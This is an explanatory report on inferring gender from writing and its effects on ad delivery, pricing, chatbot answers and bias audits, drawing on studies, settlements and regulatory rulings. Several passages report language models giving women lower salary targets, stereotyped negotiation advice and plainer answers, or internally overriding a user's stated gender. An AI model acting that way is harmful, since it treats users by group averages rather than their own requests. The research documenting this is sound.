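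Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's instructions caused the gaps. They had told Facebook to find people likely to click the link, which is what most employers would want. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but seven of the nine were still significant. So an employer who chooses the most neutral setting can still get a skewed audience, and it is hard to see how the employer would be responsible.

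None of these studies involved gender inferred from someone's writing, so the results apply to gravelpath's forum only by analogy. Most Facebook users state their gender, and Facebook may not have needed that information, because past clicks can be proxies for gender.

### Meta's settlement in the United States

In June 2022 the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing advertisements and settled the same day, so no court ruled on the allegations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the case was the department's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged disparate treatment, saying Meta had deliberately classified users by protected attributes and built algorithms that relied on them. It also alleged disparate impact, saying the algorithms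 affected groups differently.

Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. It also stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* set out the targets for the new system and provided for court oversight through 27 June 2026.

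The system compares the people who could have seen an advertisement with the people who did. If women account for 50% of the available views and 40% of the actual views, the "variance" is 10%. When the gap grows, the system changes the advertiser's bids to win more views among the underrepresented group or fewer among the overrepresented group. The settlement required a variance by sex of no more than 10% for 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements.

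Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found several weaknesses in these terms. The target counts views, so Meta could meet it by showing the same few women an advertisement repeatedly. In Lambrecht and Tucker's data, women who saw the careers advertisement tended to see it more often than men who saw it. Meta could also meet the target by taking views away from men. If 600 men and 400 women see an advertisement for a flat, cutting the number of men to 400 brings the variance to zero without any more women seeing it.

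The researchers then ran pairs of identical advertisements with and without Meta's system. The system reduced the variance, but the advertisements reached fewer people and cost advertisers more for each person reached. Imana and colleagues also gave each demographic group its own budget instead, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

A state government agency has since tried a version of this on Google. It was advertising a website for people starting businesses and wanted to reach equal numbers of women and men. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found that Google had been showing the advertisements disproportionately to users it labelled male. Google takes some users' gender from their settings, infers others' from their browsing, and labels the rest "unknown". Splitting the budget between "male" and "female" would have excluded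 the unknown users, who are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Corpus and Koenecke designed a split that included them, which reduced the skew and cost less than aiming every advertisement at users labelled male or female.

The agency could do this because its advertisements were for public information. An American employer can't do the same, because the large platforms don't let advertisers select by gender in advertisements for jobs, housing or credit. Meta also applies the restrictions to a wider category of "financial products and services", according to its *Ads and Commerce*.

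### The Dutch and French decisions

In Europe the most important cases have concerned jobs. Between 2022 and 2023 the campaign group Global Witness advertised real vacancies on Facebook in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher. Global Witness and a Dutch women's rights foundation, Bureau Clara Wichmann, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

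In February 2025 the Institute decided that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender. The complainants didn't have to explain how the algorithm worked. Their lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira say the tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds. A company whose system only optimizes for clicks therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody asked for the skew or checked for it.

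According to MediaLaws, Meta accepted that gender data could be part of the algorithm. The Institute didn't call this direct discrimination, perhaps because outsiders could measure who saw the advertisements but couldn't show what the gender data contributed. A finding of indirect discrimination needs only an unequal result without a good justification.

France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached the same conclusion in October 2025. It found that Facebook's system treats users differently "because of their gender", as quoted in HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*. It called this indirect discrimination, though the quoted wording sounds more like direct discrimination. The watchdog recommended that Meta make the delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the decision the following month, according to Reuters'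 *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Neither body can force Meta to comply. Courts give weight to their decisions, and complainants can use them in lawsuits, but so far no binding order in Europe backs their strong findings. Global Witness had earlier asked the UK equality regulator to investigate Facebook, submitting a barrister's opinion that there was "a strong suspicion" of a breach of the Equality Act.

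### Advertisements based on conversations

The studies so far tested advertisements in social media feeds, on websites and next to search results. Chatbot conversations are a newer source of information for advertisers, and a more detailed one, because people explain their circumstances at length.

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its apps. The change took effect on 16 December 2025 in most countries, though not at first in the EU, the UK or South Korea. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may start to see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership for advertising. Gender isn't on that list, and the Digital Services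 Act's ban on advertising based on sensitive data doesn't cover it either.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The company said it would match advertisements to the topic of the conversation and, if users left personalisation on, to their past chats and their reactions to earlier advertisements. It said advertisers would see only totals, such as the number of clicks, and advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

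Neither announcement describes inferring a user's gender to sell to women or men. Choosing advertisements by topic could be fairer than using a gender label, since a woman and a man who both asked about a leaking pipe would see the same advertisement for a plumbing course. The skew could return if the software also learns from past clicks who tends to take up plumbing. Outsiders will find this harder to test than Facebook's feed, because they would have to hold realistic conversations as well as buy advertisements.

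### How a seller gains from guessing

A company can also treat people differently by charging them different prices. Suppose the forum company sells a damp-testing kit that costs it £10 to supply. It has 100 female customers who would each pay up to £40 and 100 male customers who would each pay up to £30. Its most profitable single price is £30, at which everyone buys and it makes £20 on each of 200 kits, or £4,000. If it could charge women £40 and men £30, it would make £5,000. The extra £1,000 comes entirely from women, who each pay £10 more for the same kit.

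To do this online, the company has to guess each customer's gender. When it labels a man "female" and asks for £40, he doesn't buy the kit, and the company loses £20 of profit. When it labels a woman "male", she saves £10. In Zaman and Garimella's study, a language model guessed correctly for 76% of ChatGPT users. If the company's guesses are that accurate for both men and women, its profit falls to £4,280. Below about 67% accuracy, it would make more money by charging everyone £30.

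In reality, people within each group would value the kit differently. A man with water running down his walls might be willing to pay £45 for one. If the company wrongly labels him "female", he buys it anyway and pays £10 more than the other men. He is unlikely to notice, because he sees only his own price.

Economists have a serious defence of price differences. If men in the example would instead pay at most £20, the most profitable single price would be £40, at which no men buy and the company makes £3,000. Charging men £20 would make the company another £1,000 and get 100 more people a kit, and no woman would pay more than before. Student discounts work this way, and few people object to them.

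This defence depends on the numbers, though, and in the original example the second price only moved money from women to the company. Outsiders usually can't tell which situation applies. A company can also lower prices for people who can't afford much without guessing their gender, for example by selling a cheaper basic kit to anyone who wants it. The hardest objection to answer is that a woman who can barely afford £30 has to pay £40 because of what other women are willing to pay. Discrimination law exists largely to stop people being treated according to averages for their sex.

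### What the law says about prices

The economic defence is stronger for insurers, because their costs may differ between women and men. If young men have more car accidents than young women, charging both the same makes careful young women subsidise the men. A 2004 EU directive therefore let member states permit different premiums for women and men where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk.

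The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in March 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down (C-236/09). The Court reasoned that the directive aimed at equal premiums and that an exception without a time limit worked against that aim. It didn't deny that the statistics were accurate. Since 21 December 2012, insurers in the EU have had to charge the same for new contracts to women and men who differ only in sex.

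The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still allow insurers to use factors that correlate with sex, as long as they are risk factors in their own right, such as engine size. By this test, an insurer could charge someone more for driving a powerful car, but not for writing the way young men write. A device that records how someone drives would be fairer than either, though it would collect far more personal data.

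California has banned gender-based prices for services since 1995. A hairdresser may charge more for a cut that takes longer, but not because the customer is a woman. The rule also protects men, and the state's Supreme Court had already ruled in 1985 against car washes that gave women a discount on "Ladies' Day". Since 2023 another law has banned different prices for substantially similar goods marketed to different genders, such as pink and blue razors. That law wasn't written for a shop that shows two people different prices for the same razor because of their gender, but California's general ban on sex discrimination by businesses probably covers that practice.

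Since November 2025, New York has generally required businesses that use an algorithm and personal data to set someone's price to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A federal judge had dismissed a free-speech challenge to the law by shops the month before. From the notice, gravelpath would learn that personal data affected the price of the kit, but not whether that data was location, shopping history or supposed gender, or what anyone else paid.

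### Whether anyone does this

There is almost no public evidence that any company sets prices using a gender it has inferred from someone's writing. Companies can clearly guess gender from text and personalise prices, so they could combine the two, but that doesn't show that any of them do.

The most relevant official evidence comes from the US Federal Trade Commission. In January 2025 its staff published early findings on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. They had examined documents from companies that sell pricing tools and advice to at least 250 clients, from grocery chains to clothing shops. These tools could draw on a person's location, demographics, browsing history and mouse movements. The staff had promised the companies confidentiality, so they illustrated the practices with invented examples. In one, a shop identifies a customer as a new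 parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the page. The findings are good evidence that the tools exist, but they don't show how often shops use them to change prices, or that any shop used gender inferred from text.

Pricing by inferred gender may also not be worth the trouble, because past purchases and location probably predict what someone will pay better than gender does. A seller that used a crude gender guess would take on a legal risk for a small gain. A more likely problem is a pricing program that has no gender labels but learns to charge more to people who write or shop in ways more common among women. To detect this, a researcher would have to request many prices from accounts that differ only in their history, much as Imana and colleagues did with job vacancies.

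### American enforcement after 2025

Disparate impact cases have become harder to bring in the United States because the federal government has largely stopped pursuing them. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give such cases low priority. According to the order, the doctrine pushes businesses to consider race and sex to avoid being sued. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close pending cases based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

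An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so individuals can still sue over jobs and housing. But to sue, they have to know they were left out and be able to afford to prove it, and people who never saw an advertisement have little evidence that they were excluded.

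Credit is the most exposed area. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, but it doesn't mention disparate impact, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers it. Regulators had long said it did. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, proposed rules stating that it doesn't. Under that reading, a lender would still break the law by turning down applicants because its software had labelled them "female", but not by using software that marked people down for phrases women use more often, unless someone could show that the lender had chosen the phrases for that reason.

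States can enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that included a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants from its automated lending model. The case concerned race, but a state could bring a similar case over sex discrimination. How well American law protects gravelpath from an unintended skew may therefore depend on gravelpath's state.

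## How inferred gender feeds stereotypes in AI assistants and recommendations

A chatbot that doesn't choose advertisements or set prices can still treat women and men differently in how it answers questions. If gravelpath asks the forum's chatbot how to rewire a socket, it might recommend an electrician, but give the wiring diagram to members who write like most men. gravelpath wouldn't lose a job or any money, and the difference would be hard to notice because the recommendation is polite and sensible.

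### Stereotypes and averages

Suppose that on a large home-repair site, 600 of every 1,000 men and 400 of every 1,000 women like reading about electrical work. That is a true statistical generalisation about the site's users. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes stereotypes as overgeneralisations about an individual based on their group. Someone who thinks "women aren't interested in wiring" treats a difference in rates as a fact about every woman, and is wrong about 400 of every 1,000 women on the site.

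Here, a stereotype is a belief about a social group that exaggerates a difference or persists despite evidence about the person, though some writers use the word for any belief about a group, accurate or not. Someone using the site's figures properly would start with a 40% chance that a woman is interested in electrical work, then become almost certain she is once she asks how to rewire a socket. A chatbot that sends her to an electrician because of her gender gives more weight to an average for women than to her question.

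### Whether a true average can wrong someone

Suppose more women than men of a certain age leave promising careers for family reasons, and an employer who knows this hesitates to promote women. Hinsch points out in *Differences That Make a Difference* that this seems unfair to an ambitious woman who never considered leaving. The employer is right about the statistic, but may deny her a promotion because of what other women chose.

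The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, quoted in course slides from Data Responsibly, argues that even seemingly direct observation involves inference and generalisation. An employer who watches the woman work for a year still has to generalise from how similar employees turned out. The common explanation that the employer failed to treat her as an individual therefore rules out too much if taken literally, because it would make every judgement of a person unfair.

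Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, avoids this problem by basing the requirement on autonomy, people's capacity to shape their own lives. On his account, we can generalise about people and still treat them as individuals, provided we respect their individuality, which *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* calls a central facet of their moral standing. This includes giving reasonable weight to evidence of what someone has chosen to do. Gravelpath has spent two years learning how to fix a damp cellar. If the chatbot has access to those posts but bases its answer on a guessed gender, it leaves out that evidence.

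This account is less helpful for a new member who has posted nothing. An average may be the only information available, and using it may not be disrespectful. But a chatbot can ask the member what they already know about wiring, which is harder for an employer with a thousand applications to sort.

The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. Suppose a waiter believes that a Black diner will tip badly because he has seen statistics that suggest it. On Basu's view, the waiter wrongs the diner even if he serves the diner as well as anyone else and the diner does tip badly.

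One objection is that Basu seems to be asking people to commit base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common something is in a group. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* illustrates this error with Steve, who is shy, helpful and tidy. Most people guess that Steve is a librarian rather than a farmer, although far more men are farmers. But this example also supports Basu, because people get it wrong by relying on a stereotype about librarians instead of the numbers. The waiter can also think a poor tip somewhat more likely without concluding that this diner will tip badly.

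Basu's argument is also hard to apply to software, which may not have beliefs at all. It applies most clearly to an employee who reads "female, 91%" on gravelpath's account and draws conclusions from it. A complaint about a chatbot has to rest on its answers and the decisions of the people who built it.

### What three models infer from hobbies

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested whether stereotyped topics change what a language model infers about a user's gender, age, race and economic status. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user introduced themselves and then asked for advice six times, about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which are small and open, so researchers can inspect the numbers inside them.

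Most of the 404 stereotyped topics came from social science articles. They include both things a group actually prefers and things people merely associate with it, so some of these "stereotypes" may be accurate averages. There were four types of conversation.

| User states a gender | Topics | What the conversation tests |
|---|---|---|
| No | Neutral, such as bread or water | What the model infers without any hints |
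| No | Associated with one gender | Whether stereotypes produce a guess |
| Yes | Neutral | Whether the model retains what the user said |
| Yes | Associated with a different gender | Whether stereotypes override what the user said |

The researchers trained probes to detect how a model internally represented the user. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes while processing text. They trained the probes on introductions, some such as "Hi, I'm a woman" and others that revealed nothing, then applied the probes later in the conversations. They also asked the models directly, "What is my gender?", and indirectly, for example by requesting a story about the user's favourite hobby and checking which gender appeared in it.

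When users had not stated a gender, the effect of stereotyped topics varied widely between models. After six questions on topics associated with women, the probe returned "female" in 93% of Gemma's conversations, 20% of Llama's and none of OLMo's. After neutral topics, the figures were 36% for Gemma and almost zero for the other two.

The result for Gemma needs some caution. Even after neutral topics, its probe classified the user as "male" or "female" in 96% of conversations, usually "male". Gemma may encode a gender for users who have given no hint of one, or a probe trained on introductions may misclassify later parts of a conversation.

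None of the models named the stereotyped gender when asked directly, but it did appear in answers to indirect questions. After topics associated with women, 40% of Gemma's indirect answers mentioned only that gender, compared with 20% after neutral topics. Llama's figure rose by less than three percentage points. Users therefore can't reliably learn what a chatbot has inferred about them by asking it directly.

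Even when users stated their gender, the probe sometimes indicated the gender that matched the topics instead. The next table shows how often this happened.

| Stated gender and topics | Gemma | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, topics associated with women | 41% | 29% | 0% |
| Woman, topics associated with men | 29% | 39% | 6% |
| Non-binary, topics associated with women | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| Non-binary, topics associated with men | 56% | 20% | 13% |

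Even after neutral topics, the probe found the stated gender in only 44% of OLMo's conversations, compared with 94% for each of the other models. OLMo's low figures therefore don't mean that it retained the stated gender well.

Again, the models' answers changed less than their internal representations of the user did. Gemma's indirect answers mentioned only the stereotyped gender 8% to 9% of the time when users had said they were women or men, and about a quarter of the time when they had said they were non-binary. In the other two models, stereotyped topics raised such mentions by less than four percentage points.

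The simulated users were also more stereotyped than most real people. Each user's six questions all pointed to the same gender, whereas a real man might mention clothing design once in a month of questions about spreadsheets. Most of the stereotypes were American, and much larger models might behave differently. The study is good evidence that small models can override a stated gender, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens to ordinary users.

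*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* offers a comparison with larger models, although it is about age and uses only three texts. Six models had to match handwritten exam answers about happiness to a male student of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The researcher chose the answers because they ran against stereotype; the 17-year-old wrote the most formally. DeepSeek V4 attributed his answer to one of the adults in 90% of trials, while Claude Fable 5 did so in 8%. Three of the models did about as well as chance or worse, yet reported average confidence of 73% to 88%.

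Those three models most often attributed the teenager's answer to the woman. His answer was hesitant ("I am unsure if I am happy"), and people associate hesitant writing with women as well as with adults. Because the labels combined age and gender, the results don't show which association explains the models' choice.

### Changing the model's picture of the user

Researchers can also use a probe to change a model's internal picture, a technique known as steering. They multiply the probe's weights for "male", for example, by some factor and add the result to the model's internal numbers while it writes.

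Chen and colleagues, in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used steering to test whether a chatbot's internal picture of the user's gender affects its answers. They asked an open Llama 2 chatbot 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and steered it towards each gender in turn. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the genders for 28 of the questions. This is good evidence that the internal picture influences the answers, but the researchers had chosen questions whose answers might depend on gender, so the result doesn't show how often it does.

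The 19 people who tried their dashboard found less obvious differences. Three got more detailed answers after setting the gender to male, and one woman asked why the chatbot hadn't recommended hiking when she said she was a girl. Another participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then set his economic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. These are anecdotes from a small, highly educated group, but they show the kind of difference users would miss without the dashboard.

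The dashboard's probes may have learned stereotypes. Chen and colleagues trained them on conversations that language models generated for "male" and "female" users, and Neplenbroek and colleagues point out that such conversations mostly convey gender through stereotypes. Training on plain introductions avoids this problem.

As a remedy, Neplenbroek and colleagues used their own probes to steer the models towards the gender a user had stated, and this worked well. For men who had discussed topics associated with women, the share of Gemma's indirect answers that mentioned only men rose from 46% to 81%. For non-binary users in the same position, the share that mentioned only their stated gender rose from 31% to 76%. But too much steering ruined the text. At the highest setting, a story about a man's favourite hobby became a string of phrases about a son.

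Steering did little for users who had not stated a gender. When the researchers steered the models towards "no information", Gemma's mentions of the stereotyped gender fell by about six percentage points. But Llama's rose slightly, and OLMo's rose by six points after topics associated with men. Gravelpath has never stated a gender, so steering probably wouldn't help much.

Steering a model towards a user's stated gender also doesn't make its answers less stereotyped. It can stop the model from treating a man as a woman, but if the model gives women simpler advice about wiring, steering it towards "female" for a woman could make her answer worse.

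### How much answers differ

The largest test on real requests is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a typically female or male name. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

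Answers vary by chance, so the researchers also counted pairs that reversed the stereotype. For example, "ECE" in a request for projects could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the chatbot picks a meaning at random for everyone, a quarter of the pairs will give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter will do the opposite. The researchers subtracted one rate from the other, so this random variation scores zero.

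"First-Person Fairness in Chatbots" found no statistically significant difference in quality between answers to users with female names and users with male names. Harmful stereotypes appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 pairs of answers for random chats. The rate was highest when users asked for a story, exceeding 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It stayed below 1% on every task for every other model. In a check on 50 pairs, GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated closely with people's ratings (0.86).

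These results about names are reassuring, but the method couldn't detect bias triggered by how people write or what they write about. Van Koevering and Field (2026) tested writing style in *It's How You Ask*. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two ways. One version used features more common among women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other was more direct.

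Across four models, the first version tended to get plainer answers, and GPT-4's were also less formal. The effects were strongest for emails and job applications. The answers did not differ significantly in politeness or in how confident they sounded, and word count differed significantly only in GPT-4's emails. Adding a female or male name for the sign-off had almost no effect.

This shows that models respond to style, but not that they infer gender from it. A man who writes "maybe we could draft an email" would presumably get the same plainer answer. Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the answer's complexity, so the models were not simply copying the request's style. But a plainer email isn't necessarily worse. The rewriting also put several features into each request, so the average difference between real women and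 men is probably smaller.

Salary advice shows a clearer disadvantage for women. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested how models advise job candidates who are identical except for gender. In 6,000 open-ended requests that stated a gender, the models recommended an average of $2,408 more for men. The researchers then sent 80,000 requests to four models, indicating gender only through names and pronouns. All four recommended more for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The gaps were small to medium relative to the spread of recommendations, at 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations.

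The models also advised women and men to negotiate for different things. In the open-ended requests, 80% of the suggestions to ask for childcare support went to women, and 89% of those about client engagement went to men. When the four models ranked 25 job terms, the odds of remote work ranking higher were 2.3 times as great for women, while stock options ranked higher for men. The differences largely matched what 500 American adults associated with caregivers and breadwinners, although no candidate had mentioned a family.

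The two sets of findings are compatible, because a low average can hide a consistent bias in one kind of advice. OpenAI averaged over all kinds of requests, while Born and colleagues chose one where gender was likely to matter and gave the models little other information. If one chat in 1,000 were about salary, and the model gave women a lower figure in every one, the overall rate would still be only 0.1%. Neither study measured what people did with the answers.

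### How a difference can feed on itself

Recommendation systems learn from clicks, but people can only click on what they are shown. Suppose 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women on a home-repair site like reading about electrical work. The site shows a new article on the subject only to members it predicts are men, and every prediction is correct. The article gets 600 clicks from men and none from women, although 400 women would have liked it. If the next model treats missing clicks as a lack of interest, it will estimate that 60% of men and no women like the subject, a gap of 60 percentage points when the actual gap is 20.

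Wrong predictions don't fix this, because the company can learn only from its own labels. If the classifier labels 85% of each gender correctly, it labels 850 men and 150 women "male", and 570 of these 1,000 people click. The 1,000 people labelled "female" still record no clicks, although 340 of the women and 90 of the men would have been interested.

The company can break the loop by counting only people who saw the article and showing it to a random sample of the rest. If it shows the article to 100 people labelled "female", about 43 will click, and the next model will learn a rate close to the true one. But about 57 people will see an article they don't want.

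There is good evidence for parts of this loop but little for the whole. Facebook, for example, delivered job advertisements in a way that followed the existing gender mix at each employer. To show that such a skew makes the next model more biased, outsiders would need a company's click records and several versions of its software, which companies rarely share.

Language models could create a similar loop through what they write. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared how eight models associated 22 roles with gender in response to direct and implicit questions. The average share of men was 44% with direct questions and 66% with implicit ones. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%. If developers train later models on such text, those models may learn that most cooks are men, but the study didn't test this.

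Users could also become part of a feedback loop. Van Koevering and Field suggest that people who get plainer answers might start writing more directly, or stop using chatbots at work, but nobody has yet followed users for long enough to find out. If chatbots keep advising women to ask for flexible hours and more women do so, later data will make it look as if women want this.

### When adapting to gender helps

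Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has said nothing about their preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. This responds to a possible defence of the salary advice, that the models were only predicting what people want, since women may on average care more about flexible work. They also cite research in which the difference between women's and men's preferences shrank once the long-term cost in pay was made clear. The defence also doesn't explain the lower salary targets, since it would have to assume that women prefer lower pay.

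Ignoring gender can also produce bad answers. A man who tried the dashboard kept getting suggestions for dresses when he asked what to wear to a party, and he would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for men. Eloundou and colleagues accept that there is a case for adapting to users' demographics in some contexts, but they also see a case against it because names are an unreliable guide to gender.

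Medicine provides the strongest examples of advice that should differ by sex. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration told manufacturers of the sleeping drug zolpidem to halve the recommended starting dose for women, because their bodies clear it more slowly. A chatbot that gave everyone the same dose would give worse advice. But the right dose depends on how the user's body processes the drug, which their gender identity or writing style may not reveal. The chatbot could ask the user's sex in one extra question. If it guessed instead, and was right 91% of the time, 90 of every 1,000 people who asked about the dose would get advice meant for the other sex.

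Even a stated gender can lead a model to exaggerate a real medical difference. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) examined how a model associated gender with the combined type of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. When gender was mentioned explicitly, 93% of the associations were with women, compared with 61% in clinical figures. With only implicit cues, the share was almost the same as the clinical figure. One explanation the study gives is that explicit mentions may have triggered measures meant to reduce bias, which then overcorrected.

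Adapting to gender is therefore easiest to defend when gender, or the physical trait it stands in for, changes the right answer and the user has provided that information. The size of the adjustment should also match the evidence. If the chatbot doesn't have the information, it can cover both cases, for instance by giving both doses and saying who each is for.

Gravelpath's question about the socket fails the first of these conditions, because the wiring is the same whoever does the work. The answer should depend on whether gravelpath has done electrical work before and knows how to turn off the power, and the chatbot can ask about both.

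## The case for inferring gender to detect bias

Suppose the forum company changes its chatbot to stop giving women simpler answers about wiring, and wants to check that the change worked. It has to compare the answers women and men get, so it needs to know which members are women. A company that has never recorded anyone's gender can treat women worse for years without noticing. Not knowing can also be convenient for the company, because it has no figures that it would have to explain.

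The company could run its classifier on everyone's posts to fill the gap. But a label made for an audit is as likely to be wrong as one made for advertising, and just as intrusive for someone like kestrel, who hid her gender on purpose. It also stays in a database, where the marketing department may later use it.

American financial regulators have faced this dilemma over race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that companies offering credit cards and car loans must not discriminate by race but may not ask applicants their race. Regulators therefore estimated it from surnames and addresses to look for discrimination, but lenders could not use the estimates to decide who got a loan. The method supported a $98 million case against a car lender. The case was controversial, partly because researchers had found that such estimates seemed to exaggerate racial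 gaps.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose the building firm that advertised for trainee plumbers gets applications from 1,000 women and 1,000 men. The form asks for initials, a surname and a letter, but not gender. A recruiter who hasn't read the letters phones each applicant and invites 50% of the men and 30% of the women to a trial day, a gap of 20 percentage points. The firm later audits itself by running a gender classifier on the letters. It classifies 85% of the women and 85% of the men correctly.

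The classifier labels 850 men and 150 women "male", and 470 of them (425 men and 45 women) got an invitation, or 47%. It labels 850 women and 150 men "female", and 330 of them (255 women and 75 men) got an invitation, or 33%. The audit therefore measures a gap of 14 points instead of 20, because each group includes some people of the other gender.

The general formula is short. If the classifier's accuracy is a, the men's invitation rate is m and the women's is f, people labelled "male" have a rate of am + (1 − a)f, and people labelled "female" have a rate of af + (1 − a)m. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

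measured gap = true gap × (2a − 1)

At 85% accuracy the multiplier is 0.7. At 76%, the accuracy of the language model that read people's ChatGPT histories, it would be about 0.5, and at 50% the measured gap is always zero. A firm that knows its classifier's accuracy can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the multiplier. In this example, 14 divided by 0.7 gives 20.

The formula assumes that the two groups are the same size and that the classifier is equally accurate for both. If four in five applicants were men, the measured gap would be only about 11 points. The firm can adjust for this, and for error rates that differ between women and men, if it has measured them.

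The formula also assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the decision, so women the classifier labels "male" must be as likely to get an invitation as other women. That is plausible here because the recruiter hears voices and the classifier processes letters, but the assumption often fails when a decision depends on what people wrote.

### When the decision depends on gendered language

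Suppose the firm replaces the recruiter with a program that invites everyone who writes directly and rejects everyone who writes tentatively. If 70% of men and 30% of women write directly, the true gap in invitation rates is 40 points. A classifier that labels direct writers "male" and tentative writers "female" is right 70% of the time, so by the formula the audit should measure a gap of 16 points. It instead measures 100 points, because everyone labelled "male" was invited and everyone labelled "female" was rejected.

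The labels now exaggerate the gap because the women who got invitations are the ones the classifier mistook for men. Dividing by the multiplier makes the error worse, since 100 divided by 0.4 gives a gap of 250 points, which is impossible.

These numbers come from an example by Chen and colleagues about loans, which uses neighbourhood instead of writing style and race instead of gender. In their other example, the decision-maker slightly favours the disadvantaged group. In the building firm's version of that example, the program invites 80% of the women and 70% of the men who write directly. Among those who write tentatively, it invites 30% of the women and 20% of the men. Overall, it still invites 55% of men and 45% of women, because more men write directly. The audit measures this 10-point gap as 46 points.

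Chen and colleagues propose splitting each person between the groups, as researchers can do with people called Leslie. A direct writer counts as 0.7 of a man and 0.3 of a woman, and a tentative writer as 0.3 of a man and 0.7 of a woman. This gives exactly 40 points in the first example and about 18 in the second, much closer to the truth than the results from labels. For the recruiter's phone calls, however, splitting gives about 10 points, further from the true 20 than the 14 from labels.

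Weighting does badly there because it can only detect inequality that arises from what applicants write. If a man and a woman write alike and the recruiter invites only the man, weighting credits part of his invitation to women. Software that decides from the letter alone can't favor one of two people who write the same letter, so weighting suits it well. The auditor's probabilities still have to be accurate for these applicants and use everything in the letter that the program uses.

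Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had stated their race. When they inferred race only from the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, labelling applicants overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Requiring 90% certainty before labelling someone, instead of 50%, increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. American neighbourhoods are divided by race and income in a way that writing styles may not be, so an audit of gender could either overstate or understate a gap.

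### What an auditor can say for certain

An auditor who doesn't know how the mistakes relate to the decisions can still work out which gaps are possible. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) gives a method for this, which assumes the auditor has two datasets. One contains decisions and clues to gender, such as letters, but no genders, and the other contains clues and genders but no decisions.

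In the audit of the phone calls, the firm knows from the classifier's accuracy that the 1,000 people labelled "male" are 850 men and 150 women. It also knows that 470 of them got invitations, but not which ones. At most 150 of those invitations went to women, so men got between 320 and 470. Of the 330 invitations to people labelled "female", between 0 and 150 went to men. Men therefore received between 320 and 620 of the 800 invitations, and the true gap could be anything from 16 points in women's favour to 44 points in men's.

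More letters would not narrow this range, because the missing information is who got the invitations within each labelled group. The next table compares the methods. Gaps are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean a gap in men's favour.

| How the firm decides | True gap | Labels | Weighting | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By phone, without using the letters | 20 | 14 | 10 | −16 to 44 |
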